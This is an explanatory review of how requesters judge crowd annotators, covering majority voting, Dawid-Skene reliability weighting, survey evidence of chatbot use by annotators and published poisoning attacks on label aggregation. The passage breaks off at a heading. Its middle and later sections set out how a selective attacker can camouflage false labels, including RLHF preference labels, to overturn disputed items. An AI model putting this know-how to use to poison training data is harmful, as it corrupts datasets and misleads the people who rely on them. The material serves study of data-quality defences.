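# Language models as cheap predictors of annotator consensus, and how malicious annotators could hide behind them

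## How do requesters decide which annotators to trust?

Requesters are the people or companies who pay annotators to label items, such as photographs, social media posts or pairs of chatbot answers, for training or testing machine-learning systems. They seldom know the right labels beforehand, so they take agreement among annotators as a sign of honest work. Agreement is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can often guess what most annotators will answer, and an annotator who submits its guesses can agree with the others without reading the items.

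### Several labels for one item

Annotators get tired, misread instructions and sometimes click at random, and a requester with only one label per item cannot tell when this has happened. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, describe the usual remedy, which is to send each item to several annotators and combine their answers. The simplest method is majority voting, in which the requester counts every vote equally and accepts the consensus, meaning the label that most annotators gave.

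Majority voting works because unrelated mistakes rarely coincide. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and the majority of five 94.2%. More generally, Li and Yu (2014) proved in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that as long as annotators do better than guessing on average, the error of the majority vote shrinks towards zero as their number grows. Requesters collect only a few labels per item because each one costs money. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of human judgments about whether AI agents leak private information, researchers collected at least two labels per training item and three per test item, and ordered more only where there was no clear majority.

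With so few votes, one bad annotator can matter a lot. Li and Yu point out that majority voting does not distinguish a spammer from a diligent worker, so requesters need another way to tell them apart.

### Approval rates, gold questions and agreement scores

The easiest way to filter annotators is by approval rate, the share of their past submissions that requesters accepted. Marketplaces for online work, such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, record this rate, and a new requester can exclude anyone below a threshold. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) required 95%. *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of how people judge what is typical, required 98% and at least 100 earlier submissions. The rate can overstate how reliable an annotator is. In the typicality study, nine participants failed the attention checks, which are questions that only test whether someone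 is reading. Because the researchers had switched on automatic approval, they could reject only the one whom Prolific had flagged for finishing too quickly, and the other eight were approved.

Gold questions are a more direct test. The requester hides items with known answers among the real ones. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), an image-generation project that needed labelled pictures, required annotators to score at least 85% on an entry exam. After that, each task had a 10% chance of being a gold question, and wrong answers led to a block. The requesters had prepared about 2,000 gold images, roughly 2% of the dataset. Because someone has to produce the known answers, gold questions cover only a small share of the work, and requesters have to infer how annotators behave on the rest.

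Requesters cannot prepare known answers for some tasks. Companies that build chatbots, for example, ask annotators which of two responses is better and train the model on the choices, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Humans Help LLMs* that such items usually lack a true label, because annotators may legitimately prefer different responses. Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that in 2022 OpenAI selected annotators using a cut-off of 75% agreement with its own researchers, while Anthropic did not filter on agreement and banned only a few people whose data were very poor. Coyne's explanation is that OpenAI wanted annotators to extend the researchers' judgment to new cases, whereas Anthropic wanted their independent views. On that account, agreement measures quality only when annotators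 are meant to apply a single standard, and a requester who wants the range of opinion in a population should not penalize disagreement.

Where a requester does expect one right answer but has no key, the annotators' answers have to serve as the key. The plainest reliability score, an estimate of how often an annotator is right, is the share of that annotator's labels that match the consensus. For a whole group the common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

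alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement that chance would produce)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Correcting for chance matters when one label dominates. Suppose 95% of posts are harmless, and two annotators each label a random 5% of posts "toxic" without reading any. They will agree on 90.5% of posts but have an alpha of about 0. Real projects fall well short of 1. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) reports 79.2% raw agreement but an alpha of 0.585 among the researchers' colleagues, who coded research papers on language technology.

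*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German-language hate speech on TikTok, provides some direct evidence that agreement tracks quality. In its main batch of items, each labelled by three annotators, alpha was only 0.43. An outside expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with individual annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other (0.65 against 0.47 on kappa, another chance-corrected measure). We would expect this pattern if the annotators were all judging the same underlying answer with some error, though 120 items is a small check.

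### The Dawid-Skene model

A score that counts matches with the majority has an obvious flaw: when the majority is wrong, the careful annotator loses a point. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way round it. They were working on errors in patient records and wanted each observer's error rate even when nobody knew the patient's true response. The difficulty is circular. Anyone who knew the true labels could count each annotator's mistakes, and anyone who knew the annotators' accuracies could work out the most probable labels, but the requester knows neither. The Dawid-Skene model gets out of the circle by alternating between the two. With two possible labels, say "toxic" and "harmless", the steps are these:

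1. Guess the true label of every item. Majority voting usually supplies the first guess.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each annotator's accuracy p, the share of their labels that match.
3. Guess the labels again, this time letting annotators with a high p count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Step 3 is reliability weighting, and its arithmetic follows from a short argument. Take an annotator with accuracy p who answers "toxic". If the post is toxic, this answer comes up with probability p, and if it is harmless, with probability 1 − p. The answer therefore multiplies the odds that the post is toxic by p/(1 − p). Several annotators multiply the odds several times over, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote carries the weight

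ln(p/(1 − p))

and the label with the larger total wins. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known, both labels are equally common and annotators err independently, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, recount.

A small case shows how far this can depart from a plain vote. Five annotators have each labelled the same 20 posts. On one of the posts A and B say "toxic" while C, D and E say "harmless", so the first guess is "harmless". Counting matches with the majority over all 20 posts gives the following accuracies and weights:

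| Annotator | Label on the disputed post | Matches with the majority | p | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | toxic | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B | toxic | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| C | harmless | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| D | harmless | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| E | harmless | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The weights add up to 4.39 for "toxic" and 1.22 for "harmless", so the label flips to "toxic". The odds in favor of "toxic" are (9 × 9) / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 81 / 3.375, or 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. The next round recounts how often each annotator was right. If A and B were never outvoted together on any other post, no other label changes, so A and B are now right on 19 of 20 posts and C, D and E on 11. The weights of A and B rise to 2.94 each, those of C, D and E fall to 0.20 each, and the labels and weights stay the same after that.

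The requester never had an answer key. A and B won the dispute because of how they had voted on the other 19 posts. Trusting them on that basis is sensible if annotators are honest, but it also lets an annotator gain influence over disputed items by matching the others on undisputed ones.

The example simplifies the model in two ways. In step 3, the original method keeps a probability for each item (here 96% "toxic") instead of making a firm guess, and it counts partial matches in the next round. It also gives each annotator two accuracies instead of one. In the notation of Miao and colleagues, alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) is the chance of saying "toxic" when the post is toxic, and beta is the chance of saying "harmless" when it is harmless. If 95% of posts are harmless, a lazy annotator who presses "harmless" every time has a single accuracy of about 0.95 and a large weight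 of 2.94. With two accuracies, the requester can see that this person gives the same answer whatever the post contains, and the vote doesn't change the odds.

Under the logarithmic weight, one annotator with an estimated accuracy of 0.95 outvotes seven at 0.60 combined. An annotator who has matched every guess so far has p = 1 and an infinite weight, so Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, keep the estimates slightly away from 0 and 1. Li and Yu think the logarithmic weight is too aggressive when the accuracies are themselves rough estimates. For two labels, they propose the weight 2p − 1, under which an annotator at 0.95 still outvotes four at 0.60.

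An annotator who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.20, so their vote counts for the opposite label. Gao and Zhou note that such an annotator is informative once the requester detects the pattern and inverts the answers. Someone who lies on every item therefore helps the requester. Miao and colleagues designed an attack in which malicious annotators instead agree with the normal ones on items whose labels they have little chance of overturning.

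The model fits the data equally well if we swap every label and replace each annotator's accuracy p with 1 − p. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that annotators are right more than half the time on average. A requester who makes this assumption about a crowd that is wrong more often than right will choose the wrong solution and get precise but incorrect answers.

### The independence assumption

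Multiplying the odds, as in the 24-to-1 calculation, is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If we already know that a post is toxic, learning that A mislabeled it should not change our estimate of whether B did. If B had copied A's label, their two votes would be one piece of evidence, the odds would be 9 to 3.375, or about 2.7 to 1, and the 96% would fall to 73%. The weighting rule can't detect this, because the table of labels is the same whether two annotators confer or happen to agree.

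Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only "truly restrictive" assumption behind the optimal weights, since a requester can use the data to estimate how common each label is and correct for it. Mild violations of independence are common, as when two people find the same sarcastic post confusing, but the method has still worked well in practice. Annotators who all consult the same chatbot violate the assumption much more severely.

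Plain majority voting also becomes less accurate when annotators make the same mistakes, but it has less accuracy to lose. Gao and Zhou constructed a case in which most of the crowd guesses at random. Majority voting fails in that case however many annotators the requester hires, while the Dawid-Skene estimate still converges on the truth. They also found the Dawid-Skene estimate more sensitive to a wrong model of the annotators. Its extra accuracy comes from giving some people's labels more weight than others', so it suffers when the wrong people get that weight.

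### These filters in current use

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still compares its new method against majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and MACE, a related model in which an annotator either knows the true label and gives it or produces noise.

In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used nearly all the usual checks on annotators to label how long Twitter users would stay in the city they had tweeted from. They admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 95%, required at least five seconds per task and collected five labels per tweet. For each batch, they computed each worker's MACE competence score, removed all labels from the lowest-scoring worker and recomputed Krippendorff's alpha, continuing until it reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68. They discarded about 30% of the labels they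 had paid for, kept an average of 2.5 per tweet and used MACE to weight those that remained.

Alpha is bound to look better after a procedure like this, because the researchers kept removing the annotators with the lowest competence scores until it did. Some of those annotators were surely clicking at random, but others may have read an ambiguous tweet carefully and reached an unpopular conclusion, and the procedure cannot distinguish between them. Annotators whose answers follow the consensus stay in and their answers count for more, regardless of how they produced them.

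Many requesters report doing less than this. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of how researchers use people to judge long machine-written texts, found that 6% of papers included a step to filter out bad data and 22% included a procedure to ensure quality. About 30% reported how they settled disagreements, most often by majority vote. Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers and found that annotator training was reported for only 18.7% of the tasks. They caution that researchers may have followed practices they didn't report.

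### Model copiers and selective attackers

Two kinds of annotators may submit a model's answers in such a project. A model copier does so to save effort and does not intend to corrupt the data. A selective attacker wants the requester to accept particular false labels. They submit false labels on a few target items and camouflage labels, whose only purpose is to make the attacker look reliable, on most others. A selective attacker could also build a good score by reading the items and answering honestly, but using a model takes less work.

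Of the methods above, Liu and colleagues' models an annotator who isn't trying as flipping a coin, and MACE treats a spammer as a source of noise. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, observed that most reliability-weighting algorithms assume benign workers whose errors come from natural randomness. These algorithms handle a coin-flipper well, because the annotator's estimated accuracy p settles near 0.5 and their votes get a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. But an annotator who copies a model's predictions agrees with the others more often than chance, so the same formula gives their votes more weight.

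The copier and the attacker can have the same reliability score but harm the requester in different ways. The copier's errors occur wherever the model is wrong, and the requester's main loss is that labels sold as human judgment came from a model. The attacker chooses which items to mislabel. Because a reliability score is an average over items, ten false labels among a thousand lower it by at most one percentage point, even if those ten items are the only ones that matter.

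The remedies differ too. A requester who finds a copier can drop the copier's labels and order new ones. A requester who finds a selective attacker also has to check the accepted labels for items on which that person's weight overturned honest votes, as A and B overturned C, D and E. A match with a chatbot's answers is not enough to determine which remedy is needed.

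## Do annotators already use chatbots, and do any sabotage on purpose?

Annotators do use chatbots, but estimates of how often range from about 1% of submissions to more than 80% of participants, depending on the platform, the task and the method of measurement. Most of these estimates are for people who write summaries or answer surveys, not people who label data, but they are still relevant to labeling because requesters recruit for all of this work on the same marketplaces. The only evidence of deliberate sabotage is one anonymous contractor's account to a journalist.

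### Summaries written in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of chatbot use among annotators in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and because the summaries are useless unless people really wrote them. The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost when people summarize, which also supplied summaries from before ChatGPT existed. Off-the-shelf detectors did badly on such summaries (GPTZero recognized only six of ten from ChatGPT), so the researchers trained their own classifier on 128 of the older summaries and 320 from ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test summaries correctly.

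They then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It labelled 21 of them (46%) as machine-written with a cut-off at 50% probability, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off at 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% reflects only the choice of cut-off. The uncertainty from the small sample is larger, with the confidence intervals for the two figures together stretching from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the result some support, since the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

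For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific in July 2023. Three methods of estimating chatbot use gave figures between 33% and 35%. Later that month they split another 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of reducing it. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use a language model and showed them the abstract as a picture, which they could not copy as text. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in fragments of ChatGPT's interface admitted using a model.

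Summaries that the classifier labeled machine-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the other summaries, and were more similar to one another. A requester who judged workers by quality and consistency would therefore have ranked the suspected copiers above the other workers.

### Copying and pasting as evidence

Summarization is an unusually tempting task to do with a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used a more ordinary task, a survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The survey was given in July and August 2025, under five conditions, to 250 people in the United States, all of whom had approval rates above 98%.

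| Condition | Platform | Participants | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5-minute survey with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| 5-minute survey without copy and paste | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The three Prolific figures represent four people, one person and nobody, so the differences between them could easily be chance. The gap between the platforms is unlikely to be chance. The approval-rate filter did little on Mechanical Turk, where more than four in five of the people who met a 98% threshold were under suspicion.

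Xu and Malkin inferred AI use from behavior on the survey page, which recorded typing, pasting and switches to other tabs. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, participants who pasted something for every open-ended question, and participants who admitted using AI when asked at the end. In one case the pasted text included the words "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a pop-up in ChatGPT's interface. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, while 38.8% of participants on Mechanical Turk did, although some of them may have been clicking at random.

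Xu and Malkin had no ground truth, meaning no independent record of who had used a chatbot. They wrote the rules after reading the responses, and the rules caught every response they had found suspicious. That result checks the rules against their own judgment but doesn't measure how often the judgment was right. The rules could flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor and miss someone who consulted a chatbot without pasting its text. An earlier pilot was meant to supply ground truth by randomly assigning 88 students to use a model or not, but the students behaved too differently from online workers to serve as a standard.

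The pasting rules could not be applied where pasting was impossible, so the researchers judged each response in that condition by hand. The resulting 27.5% is therefore not comparable with the 83.7%. Blocking pasting did not produce better data either, as 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. The 83.7% should also not be taken as the rate for crowd workers in general, because Mechanical Turk had problems unrelated to language models. In the ordinary 5-minute condition, 40.8% of participants came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were acting together.

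### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the detectors. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked several OpenAI models to pick out machine-written answers in seven surveys. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer flagged in them was almost certainly a false alarm. GPT-3.5 flagged 6% of the answers in the old surveys and 31% in the newer ones, while GPT-4o flagged 41% and 56%. The researchers also compared each answer with answers that chatbots had written in advance. At the strictest setting, that method flagged only 2% of the answers in the newer surveys.

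Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, looked at what people had typed into ChatGPT instead of using detectors of this kind. For an earlier study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The same workers then shared their Prolific records, which show when each task began and ended. The researchers matched the chats to the tasks by time and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. The model agreed with the lead author on 88% of the 100 submissions that both coded.

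The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers had used ChatGPT on 7,100 of them, or 1.0%, with no detectable rise over the three years. Although 68.4% of the workers had used it at least once, they averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so occasional use affected only a small share of the total. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

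Self-reported AI use looks far too low beside these records. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 workers in a separate Prolific sample whether they had ever used AI on a study, and 11.3% said yes. About 63% of these workers used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users had behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the sample should have said yes. The donors may have been more active on Prolific, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. A larger share admitted using AI in a survey by Janet Xu and others, summarized by Stanford Graduate School of Business. About a quarter of Prolific participants in that survey said they sometimes used AI for open-ended answers, and under 10% said they did so very often.

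The 1% figure may be too low or too high. Three-quarters of the donors also used other chatbots, whose histories nobody collected, so their true rate may be higher. But the donors were weekly ChatGPT users, who presumably rely on it more than the average worker does, so the figure may overstate use among workers in general. Sehgal and colleagues do not determine which effect is larger. The 1% is compatible with the 33–35% from the summarization task, because the rate across all kinds of studies can be very low even if the rate is high on a few tasks that tempt workers to use a chatbot.

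Software can also complete whole surveys with nobody at the keyboard, and estimates of how often this happens differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected automated respondents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most of them resembled older scripted bots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported that Prolific had funded the study and employed its lead author. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found much higher rates, with between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failing its AI tests, against 2.4% of people tested in person.

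### Multiple-choice answers

Nearly all the prevalence figures concern free text because the detection methods depend on it. Classifiers analyze prose and pasting rules apply only to pasted text, but a click on "toxic" is the same whether the annotator or a chatbot chose the label.

Xu and Malkin say they do not know whether participants used models on the multiple-choice questions, but one result suggests that many did not. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all correctly answered a reading-comprehension question from the survey, while only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that some people paste in a model's text for the open questions and click carelessly through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is largely between platforms, and Mechanical Turk workers might have done worse on the question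 with or without a chatbot.

The donated histories are the only direct evidence, however, and they show that people do ask ChatGPT which option to pick. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of the assisted submissions, roughly 3,700 or 0.5% of the total, involved bounded answers such as choices, ratings or exact values. We don't know how often people do this on tasks made up only of such questions, because the researchers had no count of how many of the 712,930 submissions contained them. They also merged "evaluation or annotation" into a broader category with attitudes and personal facts, so there is no separate figure for labeling work.

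The safeguards have the same blind spot. Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended questions. Requesters approved 99.7% of submissions with assisted bounded answers, the same rate as for submissions without assistance. In the 60 confirmed cases where the study's instructions prohibited AI and the requester had made a payment decision, requesters approved every submission. The next requester therefore can't use an approval rate to tell whether an annotator copies.

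Copying from chatbots may be less common on labels than on summaries, since clicking takes little effort. The difference may shrink when a requester checks agreement, because random clicks lower a reliability score and a model's answers may not. In the 2025 version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro predicted that workers would soon use models for multiple-choice questions and image tasks, if they were not doing so already, because models were improving at those tasks and workers earn more by working faster.

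### What requesters and reviewers notice

In a survey that ran from August 2025 to March 2026, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, about their experience. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. Researchers who worry about the problem were more likely to respond, and one suspicious answer was enough to count, so the 44% is no guide to how many answers are machine-written. (Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey itself.)

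The 44 relied mostly on impressions to detect model use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of them. Nine had heard about it from the workers themselves. When they suspected model use, 57% excluded the answers, 39% rejected the submissions and 30% took no action against the worker.

People who train chatbots for a living face stricter rules. Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report from the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three described colleagues losing the work for using AI. One contractor had used AI and shared what they said was their own termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that "in a group of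 thousands there are tons that have been caught." Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts strictly forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Some OpenAI contractors review the work of others, and their written instructions ban AI detection tools because "They are not reliable." The ban is sensible, since Zhang, Katoh and Pei's detectors disagreed widely about the same answers. Reviewers are told instead to judge the overall pattern, looking for repetitive wording, characteristic punctuation and very fast work.

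Speed is a doubtful sign of chatbot use. The Prolific workers who admitted using a model in the summarization experiments took 22% less time than the others, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer (a median of about ten minutes against six, a difference that could be chance). The other signs on the reviewers' list are features of writing, so they can expose a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's critique of an answer, but not one who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on it. The dismissals show that copying happens in this work, but they probably overrepresent people who copied text. Nobody has published a count of people who copy text or of those who copy a chatbot's choice.

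### One admitted saboteur

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies. This person said they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They felt guilty about doing this kind of work, but doubted that their choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

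This account comes from one anonymous person, and what they did has not been independently confirmed. It does show that someone with access and a motive is more than hypothetical. But the contractor described no camouflage labels, and reliability weighting handles sabotage best when there is no camouflage. If half of their choices between two responses were random and the other half deliberately wrong, they would be right about 25% of the time, and the Dawid-Skene model would count their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. This works only when several annotators judge the same item.

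None of these studies and reports describes a selective attacker, who builds up a good score and then deliberately mislabels a few target items. This is only weak evidence that such attackers don't exist, because the signs that requesters report using all point to copied or careless work, and a selective attacker's labels need not show either.

### Model use as evidence of intent

Many people who use chatbots on these platforms do so for ordinary reasons. The most common reason in the survey that Stanford Graduate School of Business summarizes was needing help to express one's thoughts. The dismissed contractor told Cox, "I just needed a little boost". Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro warn against equating model use with cheating. Half of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable use named situations where some help from a model would be fine, such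 as polishing grammar.

Signs that an annotator used a model are weak evidence of malice. Among the weekly ChatGPT users whom Sehgal and colleagues observed, 13.5% had used it on at least 2% of their submissions. Suppose, for illustration, that one annotator in 1,000 was a selective attacker who relied on a model. A perfect test for that level of model use would flag about 136 people in every 1,000, of whom 135 would be ordinary copiers. On a platform where copying is more common, the attacker would be an even smaller share of those flagged. Scoring methods that detect copied labels have the same problem, because copied labels look alike whatever the copier's motive.

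The test would miss other saboteurs altogether. Cox's fourth contractor spoke of choosing badly and choosing at random, and mentioned no chatbot.

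## What did an attacker need to know before language models?

Before language models, an attacker who wanted to get false labels past reliability weighting had to either see the honest annotators' labels or know the right answers to most items, which meant doing the work. The attacks published between 2018 and 2023 mostly assume that the attacker can see the labels. Nearly all of them are simulations that add invented attackers' labels to a dataset that real annotators had labelled.

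### Why constant disagreement fails

The simplest attack is to contradict the honest annotators on every item. Miao and colleagues note that this may be the best attack against majority voting. It fails against the Dawid-Skene model, which discounts or inverts the votes of anyone who always disagrees.

An attacker who usually agrees has more influence. Suppose five honest annotators label every item, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.75 and so a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The attacker has matched the consensus often enough to reach 0.95, which gives a weight of 2.94. If the attacker votes against the honest majority on one item, the outcome depends on how divided the honest annotators were:

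| Honest vote | Weight for the majority's label | Weight for the other label, including the attacker | Accepted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5.49 | 2.94 | the majority's |
| 4 to 1 | 4.39 | 4.04 | the majority's |
| 3 to 2 | 3.30 | 5.14 | the attacker's |

A false label succeeds only on items that split three to two. On other items it fails and lowers the attacker's score. So the attacker has to know which label most honest annotators chose and by what margin.

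### An attacker who sees every label

Miao and colleagues turned this reasoning into an optimization problem. Their attacker controls a few annotators and chooses their labels to maximize the sum of the accuracies that the Dawid-Skene model estimates for them and the number of items whose accepted label changes. The solution is to agree with the honest annotators on items whose accepted label the attacker can't change and to vote against them on items where it can.

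In the experiments, each changed item added one point to the sum, while an attacker's two estimated accuracies together could add at most two. A good reputation therefore added very little directly, but it helped the attacker by making more changes possible.

A successful false label also improves the attacker's reputation. The model treats the false label as the true one, so the attacker gains credit for matching it and the honest annotators who voted the other way lose credit. Only false labels that fail lower the attacker's reputation.

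These attackers want to change as many labels as possible and don't care which ones, whereas a selective attacker has only a few targets, which may be hard to overturn.

The researchers added their attackers to three datasets and compared them with attackers who labelled at random or always disagreed. The effect was largest on a set of 2,134 photographs of smiles, each labelled as genuine or not by about eight annotators. When attackers made up 27% of the annotators, nearly half of the accepted labels changed, while the two simpler attacks had little effect. Two attackers among 64 honest annotators, labelling 250 photographs each, changed the results for more than 10% of the photographs, or over 200. Some of these may be photographs that neither attacker labelled, because the attackers' labels also change the estimated accuracy of the other annotators.

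The attack had less effect on the other datasets. On 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, it changed at most about 2% of the results. Extra labels per item clearly help, but they can't fully explain the difference, since 8,315 product pairs with only three labels each were also less affected than the photographs. The photographs may have been more vulnerable because honest annotators disagreed more about smiles.

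Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, object to measuring an attack by how many labels it changes. Some of the original labels were mistaken, and the attack may have corrected them by accident, so an attack that changes nearly half the labels hasn't necessarily made nearly half of them wrong.

The camouflage also worked when attackers made up 5% of annotators. The Dawid-Skene model estimated high accuracies for them compared with the honest annotators, but accuracies of around 0.5 for random labelers and far lower for those who always disagreed.

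All this assumes the attacker knows the aggregation method (the rule for combining labels) and every honest annotator's labels. Miao and colleagues made this assumption to study the worst case, and argue that an attacker could get the labels by eavesdropping on traffic between the annotators and the server. Getting all this information seems hard for an ordinary contractor or crowd worker, who normally sees only their own items.

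They also tested attackers who knew the honest labels for only part of the dataset, from 30% upwards. The attack still beat the simpler ones, and its lead grew with the share of labels known. But these attackers labelled only the items whose honest labels they had seen, so they still knew all the honest labels for every item they labelled. An annotator who takes whatever items the requester sends would not be in that position.

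### Seeing only some of the honest labels

Fang and colleagues studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as rating the strength of an emotion in a text from −100 to 100. Their dataset had 700 texts, each rated by ten of 38 annotators. CRH, one of the aggregation methods they attacked, takes a weighted average and gives more weight to annotators whose ratings are close to the result, so it favors agreement much as the Dawid-Skene model does.

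When 10% of annotators were malicious, the attack raised the average estimation error on 60 target texts to 93.69. This error is an average of squared distances, so the typical shift in a text's final rating is its square root, about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale.

A shift of 9.7 points is still large for so few attackers. The setup works out to four malicious annotators, only one of whom rated each target text alongside ten honest annotators. In a plain average of eleven ratings, that one rating would have to be about 106 points from the mean of the other ten to move the result that far. The attackers also had to stay within the range of the honest ratings to avoid standing out, so their ratings must have carried much more than an equal share of the weight.

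Fang and colleagues rewarded their attackers only for moving the target ratings, with no separate reward for looking reliable, but the attackers camouflaged themselves anyway. When they had little chance of increasing the error on a target text, they rated it much as the majority did, which raised their weight on the remaining targets. In a test where 20% of annotators were malicious, the malicious annotators had higher weights than the honest ones.

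The researchers then limited the attacker to seeing the ratings that some of the honest annotators had given to the target items. They suggest that an attacker might get these by bribing annotators, breaking into their computers or stealing their passwords. The attacker estimated the full result from this sample, and the attack caused more error as the sample grew. It beat simpler attacks in most cases but not all. The simpler attacks also used honest ratings, since they chose either a random rating within the honest range or the highest honest rating.

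Fang and colleagues tested two defenses. The one that reduced the error more removes the annotators whose absence would change the results most, but the requester has to know that an attack is under way and how many attackers there are. The other doesn't require the requester to know this. It splits the ratings of each item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and accepts the median of those averages. Both can still fail when a large share of the annotators are malicious.

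### Not knowing the aggregation method

Requesters don't usually announce how they combine labels. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the method. Their attacker plans labels against a substitute method and hopes they will also work against the real one. The attacker can also choose which items to label, and can therefore look for ones where honest annotators disagreed.

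Attacks planned against the Dawid-Skene model, or against a simpler related model with one accuracy per annotator, worked well against most of the eight aggregation methods tested. On average they overturned between 11% and 55% of previously correct labels, depending on the dataset. A requester therefore gains little protection from keeping the aggregation method secret.

The 55% comes from the same product pairs that Miao and colleagues used, with three honest labels each. The five attackers were under 3% of the annotators, but if each labelled half of the items, as the setup suggests, they supplied about 45% of all the labels. Their share of the annotators therefore understates how much labelling the attack took.

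"Black-box" in the paper's title refers only to the aggregation method. The attacker still sees the honest labels. In one test, the attackers could see the honest labels for only 30% of the items and labelled only those. They overturned between 0.16% and 1.84% of the correct labels. The 0.16% was on the tweets, where it amounts to one or two out of 1,000. When attackers could see every honest label and each labelled up to 40% of the items, a similar attack overturned a few percent on three of the datasets and up to about 20% on the fourth. The two tests used different aggregation methods, so the comparison is rough, but hiding most of the labels seems to have weakened the attack considerably.

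Chen and colleagues also checked whether their attackers would pass ten gold questions. Across the four datasets, the attackers averaged 0.817 and honest annotators 0.814, so the attackers would blend in. Chen and colleagues describe the attackers as more able than normal participants on average, but the difference is very small, and the attackers scored lower on two of the four datasets.

### Knowing which questions are gold

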